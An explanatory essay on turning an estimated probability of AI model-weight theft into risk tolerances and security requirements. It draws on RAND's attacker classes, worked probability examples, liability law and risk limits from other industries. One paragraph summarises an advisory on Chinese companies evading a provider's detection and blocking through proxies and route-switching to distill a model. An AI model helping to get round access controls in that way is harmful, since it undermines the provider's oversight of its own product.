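# Turning an estimated probability of AI model theft into security requirements and risk tolerances

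## What a theft probability measures and what it has to be compared with

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training on huge datasets sets these values, which determine how the model responds to any input. A developer usually keeps the file on servers it controls and sells access to the model's output. Anyone who obtains a copy of the file can run and modify the model without the developer's safeguards.

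Security specialists can estimate the probability that an AI model will be stolen, say 13.5% a year. The estimate has practical consequences only when someone compares it with a limit on the risk that the developer or the public will accept. That comparison can then settle which defences to build, how much to spend on them, and whether to train or release the model.

### Why thieves want the weights

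*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, explains the attraction of stealing weights mainly by the cost of training. Training a leading model takes large amounts of computing power, data and algorithmic work, and the reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids all of this but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the architecture, the structure that the weights fill, but may be able to infer it from the weights file.

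*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes stolen weights as "immediate, deployable capability". It contrasts them with a stolen training technique, which is of little direct use to anyone without the computers, data and engineers to apply it. Weights are therefore worth stealing even for a group that could never have trained a comparable model, if it can find the hardware to run one.

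A paying customer can also copy a good deal through distillation, by collecting a model's answers in bulk and training another model on them. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens this way, and judge that it shortened the companies' development times and cut their costs. Product access therefore has some value to a rival. But the companies had to work around terms of use, regional restrictions, detection and blocking. According to the agencies, they bought access through a grey market of proxies, spread their requests over many providers and switched routes automatically when one closed. They also still had to train their own models, whereas a thief with the weights already has the model, with no account that the developer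 can close and no monitoring to evade.

A developer cannot recover control of a model file once it has been stolen. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Since a single theft is enough to end the developer's control, the natural quantity to measure is the probability of at least one theft, whether or not the developer notices it. Including unnoticed thefts matters because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of never became public.

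### Classes of attacker and levels of defence

The probability of theft depends on who attempts it. RAND sorts attackers by operation rather than by organisation, because the same intelligence agency may run a routine operation against one target and a top-priority operation against another. It defines five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5. Each definition describes a team, and an operation falls within the class if it is roughly as capable as that team or less capable. Each class also includes the capacities of every class below it.

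| Class | Team and time | Budget for the operation | Starting position | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional security skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority targets |
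| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
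| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades | The few operations to which the most capable states give highest priority |

The steps on this scale are uneven, with the budget limit rising tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. OC3 also combines two different kinds of attacker, an outside criminal syndicate and a senior researcher acting as an insider. RAND grouped them because defending robustly against either takes a comparable investment, though the measures only partly overlap.

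Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the five classes. RAND defines SL1 as a system that can likely thwart amateur attempts, SL2 as one that can likely thwart most OC2 efforts, SL3 as one that can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats, and SL4 as one that can likely thwart most OC4 operations. SL5 is defined more weakly, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations. The levels are cumulative. SL1 amounts to sensible use of standard commercial products, while at SL5 all weights not in production use are kept on a network with no connection to the outside world. The definitions don't include a number for how often attackers would still succeed against a system that can "likely" thwart them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same scale but relabel it WSL1 to WSL5, to distinguish the security of weights from that of research ideas.

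A security level is a standard that a developer may meet fully, partly or only on paper. An attacker faces the developer's security posture, which is the defences in place and working at a given time.

### One attempt, one year, a model's lifetime

The most basic quantity is the attack-success probability, the chance that one serious operation by a given class of attacker against a given security posture ends in theft of the weights. RAND published expert scores, from 1 to 5, for individual techniques such as bribing an employee or exploiting unpatched software. These scores do not estimate the attack-success probability, because a technique counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even when other steps remain. They also generally assume a target at about SL1, not a well-defended laboratory.

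RAND adds that when many operations of a class are likely, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the score for a single operation. The annual theft probability accounts for this because it is the chance of at least one successful theft in a year, across all attackers and all their attempts. The lifetime probability is the same chance over the whole period in which the model is worth stealing, which might end when the developer publishes the weights or when equally capable models are freely available.

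Converting between these quantities takes a little standard probability theory. If one operation succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent operations all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer does not know n in advance. The usual remedy is to suppose that attempts arrive at random around a steady average rate, a model known as a Poisson process. Successful attempts then arrive at random too, at a rate equal to attempts per year multiplied by success per attempt, and the rates for different classes of attacker simply add:

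L = (attempts per year × success per attempt), summed over the classes of attacker

The chance that t years pass without any theft is exp(−Lt), so the chance of at least one theft is:

P(t) = 1 − exp(−Lt)

L is the average number of successful thefts per year, not a probability, and with enough attackers it could exceed 1. When L is small, it nearly equals the annual probability of at least one theft. As L grows, it exceeds that probability by a widening margin, because it also counts repeat thefts of the same model.

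This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the rates and the security posture stay constant. RAND notes that well-resourced attackers look for flaws in widely used software and exploit them across many operations. Operations that depend on the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose that OC4 attackers average two attempts a year, with an average success probability of 15%. If the attempts are independent, the chance of theft in a year is 25.9%. But suppose the 15% is an average over two equally likely situations, one in which a hidden flaw gives each attempt a 30% chance and one in which there is no flaw and no attempt can succeed. The annual chance is then 22.6%, because the successes are concentrated in the situation where the flaw exists. Dependence can also raise the chance of theft above the formula's estimate, as when an attacker learns from a failed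 operation and is more likely to succeed the next time.

### An invented developer

An invented developer has one advanced model that will remain worth stealing for two years. All figures in this example are illustrative. The developer expects three serious theft attempts a year from OC3 attackers, two from OC4 and 0.2 from OC5, which is one top-priority state operation every five years on average. It leaves out OC1 and OC2 because it assumes that defences at SL3 or above stop practically all of their attempts. Real figures come from expert judgement, incident records and tests of the defences, and they are uncertain.

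The next table gives the developer's illustrative success probabilities per attempt under three postures, and what follows from them.

| Posture | OC3 success (3 attempts a year) | OC4 success (2 a year) | OC5 success (0.2 a year) | L | Theft within one year | Theft within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 2% | 15% | 60% | 0.48 | 38.1% | 61.7% |
| SL4 | 0.5% | 3% | 35% | 0.145 | 13.5% | 25.2% |
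| SL5 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% | 0.033 | 3.25% | 6.4% |

For the SL3 row, L = 3 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.06 + 0.30 + 0.12 = 0.48. The annual theft probability is then 1 − exp(−0.48), or 38.1%, and the two-year probability is 1 − exp(−0.96), or 61.7%. Calculated the same way, L is 0.015 + 0.06 + 0.07 = 0.145 at SL4 and 0.003 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.033 at SL5.

The assumption that operations arrive at random has little effect on the result. If exactly three OC3 and two OC4 operations took place at SL3 every year, with a one-in-five chance of a single OC5 operation, the annual probability would be 40.2% instead of 38.1%. That difference is small compared with any realistic uncertainty in the inputs.

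The main source of risk changes with the security level. At SL3, OC4 attackers account for 0.30 of the 0.48 total. At SL5, OC5 attackers account for 0.02 of the 0.033 total, even though they attack only once in five years, because the stronger defences cut the other attackers' chances of success by much more. The totals alone don't show this shift, which the developer needs to know about before deciding what to build next.

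### Figures with a part missing

A theft probability should be stated with a period, a set of attackers and a security posture, but people easily leave out all three in conversation. For example, the invented developer's chance of losing the weights is 3.9% in any one month at SL3 and 3.25% in a whole year at SL5. A director who hears only "between three and four per cent" both times will think the two situations are much alike, although the rate of theft is more than fourteen times as high at SL3.

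Failing to specify the attackers causes a similar problem. RAND designed SL3 to stop OC3 operations, so a security team at that level might naturally report only its risk from OC3. For the invented developer, that risk is 5.8% a year, but including OC4 and OC5 raises it to 38.1%. The chance that a single attempt succeeds at SL3 ranges from 2% to 60% depending on the attacker, so the statement "an attack has a 2% chance of success" may be true but badly misleading.

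Posture is perhaps the easiest to get wrong, because developers plan their defences long before they finish them. If the invented developer has budgeted for SL4 but still operates at SL3, a reported probability of 13.5% applies only to its planned defences. If it reaches SL4 halfway through the year, L for that year is half of 0.48 plus half of 0.145, or 0.3125, and the chance of theft is 26.8%. The gap between planned and current security is a practical worry because Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, relayed assessments placing both companies at or below SL3.

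### What the number has to be compared with

Suppose the developer has avoided all these mistakes and reports that, at SL4, the chance of at least one theft by OC3 to OC5 attackers within a year is 13.5%. To judge whether that is acceptable, the developer still needs a maximum acceptable probability to compare it with. Given the same estimates, SL3 would be enough if the maximum were 40% a year, but the developer would need SL4 if it were 20% and SL5 if it were 5%.

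RAND's scale cannot supply the missing limit. RAND cautions that the security levels do not by themselves imply what security outcomes are required. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their extension of the scale "conditional rather than prescriptive", meaning that it describes the defences needed if one has decided to stop a given attacker. There is also no accepted number to borrow from elsewhere. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw described the world's risk management frameworks as immature, with "limited quantitative benchmarks".

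The limit has to come from a risk tolerance, which is a measurable bound on a particular risk, usually the maximum probability of harm of a stated size over a stated period. Some thefts may lead to catastrophe and others to little more than lost sales, so the developer must derive a theft ceiling from the tolerance. This ceiling is the highest annual theft probability compatible with the tolerance.

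First, someone with the authority to do so sets a numerical risk tolerance. If thefts could cause losses of many sizes, the developer checks the whole range of losses against that tolerance. The developer then uses the theft ceiling to work out the attack-success probability that the defences must achieve, and uses that probability to choose a security level and a set of measures. It tightens the requirement to allow for attackers who adapt and for errors in the estimate, and decides which further controls it must pay for. Finally, it tests whether the finished defences meet the requirement, and makes training and release depend on the result.

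## Deciding who sets the tolerance

Most of the harm from a stolen model would fall on people outside the company that developed it. The developer can set its own risk tolerance, but if it weighs only its own losses, it will accept far more risk than those people would.

### Private and third-party loss

Suppose a theft from the invented developer costs $20 billion on average. All the figures for this developer are illustrative. The developer bears $2 billion of the cost, mainly through lost sales. The other $18 billion is third-party loss, which falls on people other than the developer, such as victims of cyberattacks that criminals carry out with the stolen model.

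Moving from SL3 to SL4 cuts the annual theft probability from 38.1% to 13.5%, or by 24.6 percentage points, and costs $1.5 billion a year. If we count the loss only once in any year with a theft, the yearly benefit is:

Benefit to the developer = 0.246 × $2 billion = $0.49 billion

Benefit to everyone, including the developer = 0.246 × $20 billion = $4.92 billion

A developer that counts only its own losses will not spend $1.5 billion to save $0.49 billion, even though each dollar spent would prevent more than three dollars of harm overall. Economists call the harm that falls on others an externality, and a more accurate theft estimate would not remove it. SL4 would pay for itself only if the developer bore at least $6.1 billion of the $20 billion in harm, about three times its actual share.

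If the developer stays at SL3, it accepts a 38.1% annual chance of theft, whether or not anyone has approved that figure as a tolerance. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that no AI developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance of the kind it recommends. Instead, developers set one implicitly through the safety measures they choose, and most outsiders cannot tell what it is.

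### What liability law can repair

One remedy is to make the developer pay for all the harm. If courts could charge it the full $20 billion after a theft, SL4 would be worth $4.92 billion a year to the developer, which would give it a strong reason to buy SL4.

A company cannot lose more than it owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explained that parties whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause treat any liability above their assets as equal to their assets. In one of his examples, an electric utility with $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the most it can lose is $100 million. Once the plant is built, the utility may also spend too little on safety.

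By the same arithmetic, if the invented developer owned $5 billion, SL4 would save it at most 0.246 × $5 billion, or $1.23 billion a year, and it would stay at SL3. It would need assets of $6.1 billion before liability changed its decision.

Liability can fail even for a much richer developer if most of the expected harm comes from rare disasters. Suppose, for illustration, that nine thefts in ten cost $1 billion and the tenth costs $191 billion. The average is still $20 billion. A developer with assets of $50 billion would pay $1 billion in each of the nine ordinary cases and $50 billion in the tenth, or $5.9 billion on average. SL4 would then save the developer $1.45 billion a year, slightly less than its price.

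These figures assume strict liability, under which a company pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than due care. Shavell shows that this gives a stronger incentive, because meeting the standard removes liability entirely instead of just making it less likely. If a court would treat SL4 as due care, the invented developer would choose SL4 once its assets reached about $4.6 billion. But someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and under this rule a judge does so after the theft, by deciding what counts as due care.

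Lawsuits are also poorly suited to model theft. Victims would have to learn of the theft and trace their losses to it, which is hard if most major state attacks stay secret, as RAND's experts suggested.

In principle, compulsory insurance is the most promising of the repairs that Shavell considers. A fair premium for the invented developer's third-party losses would be about $6.9 billion a year at SL3 and $2.4 billion at SL4, and the saving of more than $4 billion would justify the $1.5 billion upgrade. This works only if the insurer can see how good the security is. Otherwise the premium stays the same whatever the developer does, and the developer has less reason to take care than it had without insurance. Shavell gives the example of a utility worth $200 million that must carry a $1 billion policy and cuts spending on inspections and staff training that the insurer never sees. *Minimum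 Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) reaches the same conclusion about required insurance. For model weights, an insurer can probably confirm that a secure network exists more easily than it can confirm that staff follow the rules for using it.

The other remedies also have defects. A minimum-asset rule excludes small companies that could pay for the harm they are expected to cause but not for the worst case. Direct safety regulation depends on what the regulator knows, and it doesn't charge companies for the harm that remains after they comply. Shavell suspects that some combination would work best. Liability and insurance can narrow the gap between private and public interests, but when a theft could cause harm many times greater than the developer's assets, someone still has to set a limit on the risk in advance.

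### The candidates

Managers have only part of the knowledge needed to set the limit, although their knowledge of the system is the usual argument for leaving the decision to them. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies understand their models and how customers use them, while governments hold intelligence about malicious actors and society's weak points. In the theft calculation, the developer is better placed to estimate how often an attack on its defences would succeed. A government probably knows more about how many attacks to expect and what thieves could do with a stolen model.

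Management can decide quickly and without showing its defences to anyone. But managers benefit from releasing the model and bear little of the harm. Koessler and colleagues warn of motivated reasoning, because a company that chooses its limit after seeing the estimate has strong incentives to find the estimate acceptable.

A board of directors can reduce that danger by setting the limit before managers produce their estimate. The board has access to the same secrets as managers, can overrule them, and brings more independent judgement. But directors answer for the same company, so on the invented figures they too would count a $2 billion loss when the loss to the world is $20 billion. Giving them the decision also doesn't change who suffers if the judgement is wrong.

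Insurers have money at stake and can compare many clients. However, an insurer cares whether the premium covers the expected claims, so it can accept a high risk if the premium is high enough. It also has no reason to count harm that the policy excludes or that exceeds the policy's limit.

Standards bodies could draw on expertise from several companies to set a common limit for competing developers, but they tend to work slowly and are unelected. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that existing AI risk management standards mostly address narrow systems and predate today's general-purpose models.

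The case for having regulators set the tolerance is that model theft can harm people outside the company. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set limits on harm to society, and better incentives to set them well. A regulator can also bind every developer, so that a careful company does not lose business to a careless one. The main objection is that a limit works only if the estimates compared with it are accurate. A binding limit gives developers a reason to produce artificially low estimates, and the regulator may have to make its own estimates to detect this. To do so, it would need expertise that it may not have and details of the developers' defences, which it would then have to keep secret.

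Legislatures have the strongest claim to decide for the people who would bear the harm, but they are poorly suited to revising a technical limit every few months. They can instead instruct an agency to set the limit. The public would suffer most of the $18 billion in third-party losses, but it cannot inspect classified intelligence or a developer's security plans.

Secrecy is a good reason to restrict who estimates the probability of theft, but a poor reason to restrict who sets the tolerance. People can have a view on how much risk of a disaster they would accept in a year without knowing how a developer guards its weights.

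### How aviation and nuclear power assigned the decision

The US Federal Aviation Administration, not aircraft makers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures, which Campos and colleagues give as less than one per billion flight hours. They take this as the model for AI and argue that regulators should in principle set the tolerance through democratically legitimate processes.

The American nuclear case shows what such a process can involve. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, a presidential commission made recommendations that led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to draw up safety goals for reactors. In April 1981 the NRC held a three-day workshop on how to develop a goal, with participants from industry, universities and public interest groups. According to its history of the project, the NRC published a draft for public comment in February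 1982 and a revised statement in March 1983, which began a two-year evaluation. It adopted the final policy in August 1986.

The first goal is qualitative. As NRC (1999) restates it, people should "bear no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear plants. According to Koessler and colleagues, the NRC also considered the risks of coal, the competing way to generate electricity. Such a statement doesn't define "significant", but it records a public choice about what to measure the risk against, and engineers can then argue about numbers within it. The NRC was still inviting public comment on changes to the policy in 1999.

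The nuclear regulator took seven years after the accident to finalise its policy. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issued nine versions of its own safety policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. An AI regulator that took seven years would risk setting its first limit for models that no longer mattered. This is a serious argument against copying the nuclear timetable, but a weaker one against copying the division of labour, because a tolerance for harm to the public need not change with each new model, even if the estimates and defences must.

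### Inferring acceptable risk or deciding it openly

Whoever sets the limit can base it on people's behaviour, as the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed in 1969. His approach uses economic and accident data to infer the balance of risk and benefit that society has already accepted, and holds a new technology to the same balance. The attraction of using behaviour rather than surveys is that people bear the consequences of what they do.

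The approach assumes that people know the risks they live with and have some power to change them. When psychologists surveyed 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, the respondents generally judged the current risks of 30 activities and technologies to be too high. They saw little connection between how risky these were and how beneficial they were, but said they would accept higher risks for greater benefits. The survey therefore supported Starr's idea that people will trade risk for benefit, while undermining the assumption that existing risks show what trade they want.

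The assumption is especially doubtful for model theft. A driver can choose to drive less, but someone whose bank or hospital is attacked using a stolen model never chose that exposure and probably didn't know that the developer's security affected it.

Asking people has problems too. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a review for the NRC while it was developing its goals, cautions that people may have no settled preferences about novel risks, so small changes in a question's wording can greatly influence their answers. If a poll asked the public to choose between a 1% and a 0.1% annual chance of an AI disaster, the answers might depend mostly on how the pollster described the disaster. Letting a group of people examine the costs of each limit and the model's benefits before they answer would be more informative.

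The review also compares three ways for officials to decide: relying on the judgement of technical experts, searching for historical precedents, and calculating the best option with formal analysis. Fischhoff and colleagues conclude that each method favours particular interests, and that choosing one is a political decision about "who should rule and what should matter". They also reject a single number for acceptable risk, because acceptability depends on the alternatives. The invented developer's 13.5% annual theft probability might be tolerable if the only alternative were to give up a valuable medical model, but intolerable if modest extra spending would halve it.

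Starr's method is one of those searches for precedent, and it could still serve as a check on a proposed tolerance for theft. If the proposed limit allowed far more harm than society accepts from aviation or nuclear power, its supporters would have to explain why. The method cannot replace an open decision, because somebody has to choose which precedents count. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators appear to have simply copied limits from other industries or countries, and that few systematically analyzed costs and benefits. Copying is quick, but the researchers doubt that any existing industry is a good match for AI's potential benefits.

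Openness about the method also shows which question the board asked. Fischhoff and colleagues emphasise that how people define a problem often determines the answer. If the invented developer's board asks how much theft risk the company can survive, it will consider the $2 billion, but if it asks how much harm the company may impose on others, it has to consider the $18 billion. The minutes might record either one as a discussion of risk tolerance.

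### Who decides now

Developers currently mostly set their own risk tolerances. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The companies could choose the thresholds themselves and, as Koessler and colleagues note, could define them by what a model can do instead of by the probability of harm.

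Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how one company makes the decision. Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, internal experts assess the risks and draft a report, and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. After approving the report, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps to choose the board.

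The board and the trust must also give explicit approval if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, which means arguing that the company's models add relatively little to the danger from other developers' models. This is a sensible place for an extra check. Koessler and colleagues point out that if every company takes its competitors' expected behaviour into account, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

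The policy does not state a maximum probability of harm. It recommends that all developers make a strong argument that the theft of weights will not make catastrophic harm "significantly more likely", but Anthropic does not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. For its own decisions, Anthropic promises to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. In practice, the tolerance is whatever the two approving officers judge to be justified at the time. In marginal-risk cases, the board and trust make this judgment too. Outside reviewers may criticise the reasoning in public, but they cannot veto the decision.

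*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that the first version of the policy made a stricter commitment, under which Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic says it loosened this commitment because of a collective action problem, in which one developer pauses, others carry on, and those with the weakest protections set the pace of development. Critics may reasonably see this as a company relaxing its own limit once the limit became burdensome. Either way, a developer's risk tolerance is unstable as long as the developer can revise it alone. Anthropic favours a system in which third parties decide whether the safety arguments of all relevant developers are adequate.

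The laws passed so far leave developers to decide how much risk is too much. GovAI describes company policies like Anthropic's as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, which helps to explain why the laws leave so much to the companies. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm but sets no maximum probability for that harm, and a tolerance needs both. New York's law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) also lists protecting whistleblowers among its main duties. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does a similar Illinois law, SB 315. A duty to publish a framework lets outsiders see how a developer reasons about risk, but it doesn't limit the risk a developer may accept.

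The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer. Ziosi and colleagues describe it as requiring developers to apply criteria for accepting risk, with a safety margin for errors in their assessments and for protections that fail. But the code allows risk estimates in many forms, from a label such as "moderate" to a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros. Developers must therefore have a limit, but they largely choose its level and units. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies apply their thresholds so differently that outsiders struggle to understand the risks or the choices behind them.

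Until a regulator sets a tolerance, Campos and colleagues recommend that developers state their own explicitly, consult the public and any relevant regulators, and justify significant departures from the norms of other industries. Outsiders can then compare the published tolerance with what they would accept themselves, which makes the developer's conflict of interest visible, though it doesn't remove it.

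The invented developer's board sets the tolerance before the security team presents its estimate, and counts the full $20 billion loss instead of the company's $2 billion share. The company publishes the tolerance and the reasons for it but keeps the details of its defences secret. If a regulator later sets a stricter tolerance, the regulator's will apply.

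## Stating the tolerance in numbers

A board that wants to limit the risk of theft usually starts with a statement of risk appetite, which describes in general terms how much and what kind of risk an organisation is willing to take. Klotz's *Creating Cyber Risk Tolerance Statements* gives an example that begins "We are willing to accept moderate cyber risk". A company could have its model weights stolen every year without clearly violating that statement. A risk tolerance has to be specific enough to show whether an estimated risk exceeds it.

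### The five parts of a tolerance

NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), the American standards agency's guide to handling cybersecurity within enterprise risk management (ERM), uses examples to explain the difference between risk appetite and risk tolerance. In one, a retailer states its appetite as wanting as little disruption as possible to the websites its customers use. Its tolerance lets regional managers permit outages of up to two hours that affect no more than 5% of customers. In another, a university expects students to lose some laptops and accepts the loss or theft of up to 10% of them, provided that students keep no sensitive university data on them.

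An auditor could check either tolerance, but both have gaps. The retailer's doesn't limit how often outages can happen, so a two-hour outage every afternoon would comply. The university's doesn't specify a period, and losing 10% of laptops in a year is much worse than losing 10% over a four-year degree.

A complete tolerance has five parts: the event, its severity, the probability, the period and the owner. A weak statement about weight theft might contain only the first:

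"We have a very low appetite for theft of our model weights and maintain industry-leading security."

With illustrative figures, the invented developer's board could rewrite it as:

"The probability that thefts of our model weights in any one year cause total losses of at least $20 billion must not exceed 2%. The chief security officer is responsible for keeping the risk within this limit."

The new wording still needs some definitions. "Theft" has to include thefts by employees and thefts that nobody notices. "Total losses" has to include harm to other people anywhere in the world, because criminals can use a stolen model against targets in any country. The board also has to decide which harms a theft has caused. Koessler and colleagues suggest using the legal "but for" test. Applied to theft, it would count a harm only if it would not have happened without the stolen model. A cyberattack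 that criminals could have carried out just as well with a freely available model would not count.

A 12-month limit suits a company's annual planning, but Koessler and colleagues point out that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so the harm could fall outside that period. The invented developer avoids this problem by counting each theft in the year it happens and including all the losses that follow, whenever they occur.

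The owner is the person who must act when the estimate rises above the limit. Campos and colleagues recommend making a named senior manager the owner of each risk and having a separate chief risk officer challenge that manager's decisions. The board, which set the tolerance, oversees both.

### Limits in other industries

Regulators in other fields have set numerical risk limits for decades, but the limits are hard to compare because they use different units. The table converts the main ones to annual probabilities.

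| Limit | How regulators state it | Chance in one year | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft systems | 1 in a billion per flight hour | 1 in 114,155 for an aircraft that never lands | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing |
| British nuclear risk to an individual | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | The same | Death of a member of the public |
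| British societal risk | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year | The same | An accident at a major industrial site kills 50 or more people |
| US nuclear safety goal for accidents | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents | About 1 in 2 million | Prompt death of an average person living near the plant |
| US nuclear safety goal for cancer | 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes | About 1 in 500,000 | Death from cancer of an average person living near the plant |
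| European insurers' capital | 99.5% confidence over one year | 1 in 200 | Losses exceed the insurer's capital |

The aviation figure looks strict largely because of its unit. Campos and colleagues convert it to one failure in 114,155 aircraft-years, which assumes an aircraft that flies around the clock. For an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year, the annual chance is about one in 333,000. But the limit applies separately to each type of failure, and the regulators who set it assumed that about 100 types could destroy an aircraft. Together these could cause one catastrophe in 10 million flight hours, or one in about 3,300 years for the same airliner.

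Koessler and colleagues describe a similar effect in American rocket launches. Regulators used to limit each of three hazards (explosive debris, toxic release and blast) to 30 in a million, then replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. The old limits added up to 90 in a million, so the total barely changed, although the new figure looked more than three times as lenient. Similarly, a developer with separate limits for theft by criminals, spies and employees would have to add them up to learn how much risk it had accepted. A company with several models faces the same problem, and NIST explains why it is useful to combine measures from individual systems into a picture of the whole enterprise.

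Regulators largely agree about risk to individuals, and many use a limit of one in a million a year, but their limits for large accidents vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Existing limits could therefore support tolerances for catastrophe that differ by a factor of 100,000.

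### Applying these limits to deliberate attack

In its 1986 policy statement, the NRC excluded sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material from the American nuclear goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks.

The aviation limit depends on evidence that security teams cannot obtain. Engineers can measure how often each of three independent computers fails and multiply the rates. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. That calculation assumes the failures are independent, but an attacker who finds a flaw in software that all three computers share can disable them together, and will choose the moment when this does most damage. A developer that set a limit of one in a billion on the hourly chance of theft would have no way to show that it had met the requirement.

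Limits on harm carry over from accidents to theft better than limits on failure do, because a death is no more acceptable when someone intended it. The British limits on deaths are therefore relevant, but the limit on each person's risk is far too permissive when applied to the whole world. A one-in-a-million annual risk to each of 10,000 people near a power station means an average of one death per century, while the same risk to each of 8 billion people means 8,000 deaths a year. A stolen model could expose a very large population to harm at once, so its developer needs a limit on total deaths.

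The insurers' standard is closest in form to what a developer needs, because it covers a full year's losses, measured in money, including those from fraud and other deliberate acts. But its level, a one-in-200 chance each year, is a poor guide. The standard protects customers from an insurer's collapse, after which supervisors can often arrange for another company to take over the policies. Victims of a stolen model would have no such rescue. If developers accepted the same yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, the chance of at least one in a century would be 39%.

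The NRC's method of tying its goals to existing risks could also work for theft. A regulator might require that stolen models add no more than a small percentage to the losses that cybercrime already causes. It would have to use losses from a fixed year as the baseline, or the limit would allow developers to impose more harm each time cybercrime got worse.

### Proposals for AI

Koessler and colleagues would use a numerical limit on harm mainly to set capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger protections. The developer first decides how much risk is acceptable, then builds a risk model that traces the steps from a model's abilities to the harm. In one example, a terrorist group steals the weights, gets an idea for a biological weapon, develops the weapon and uses it to kill people. Finally, the developer finds the level of ability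 at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit, and requires better security from that level on.

They prefer this indirect route because developers can test a model's abilities much more reliably than they can estimate the risk of harm. This route also lets a company use the same units for different dangers, so it doesn't spend heavily on preventing cyberattacks while neglecting a greater biological risk. They suggest having separate assessors estimate each step, to make it harder for a company to produce a conveniently low estimate.

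For now, Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform decisions without determining them. Exceeding a limit might oblige a company to notify its board or test the model further. Using limits this way is reasonable while estimates are so poor, but managers can easily override a limit that is only one consideration among many. Requiring the board's explicit consent to exceed a limit would keep some flexibility without leaving the decision to the people who most want to release the model.

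Campos and colleagues turn the tolerance into pairs of measurable quantities. A key risk indicator measures the danger, for instance by the model's score on a test of hacking ability. A key control indicator measures how well the protections work. When the risk indicator reaches a set threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching target. In their fictional example, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, must maintain security level 3 to keep the annual probability of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

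Fixing any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control target determines the third. Suppose theft of a more capable model is four times as likely to cause damage above the limit. To stay within the same tolerance, the developer must cut the probability of theft to about a quarter of what it was. If it cannot, it has to restrict the model's abilities or admit that it is accepting more risk.

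Someone has to link test scores to probabilities of harm, and Campos and colleagues propose surveying experts in several rounds to do this. The experts might decide, for example, which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large American company by ten percentage points. Those tasks would then form the test. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that making these links is still difficult.

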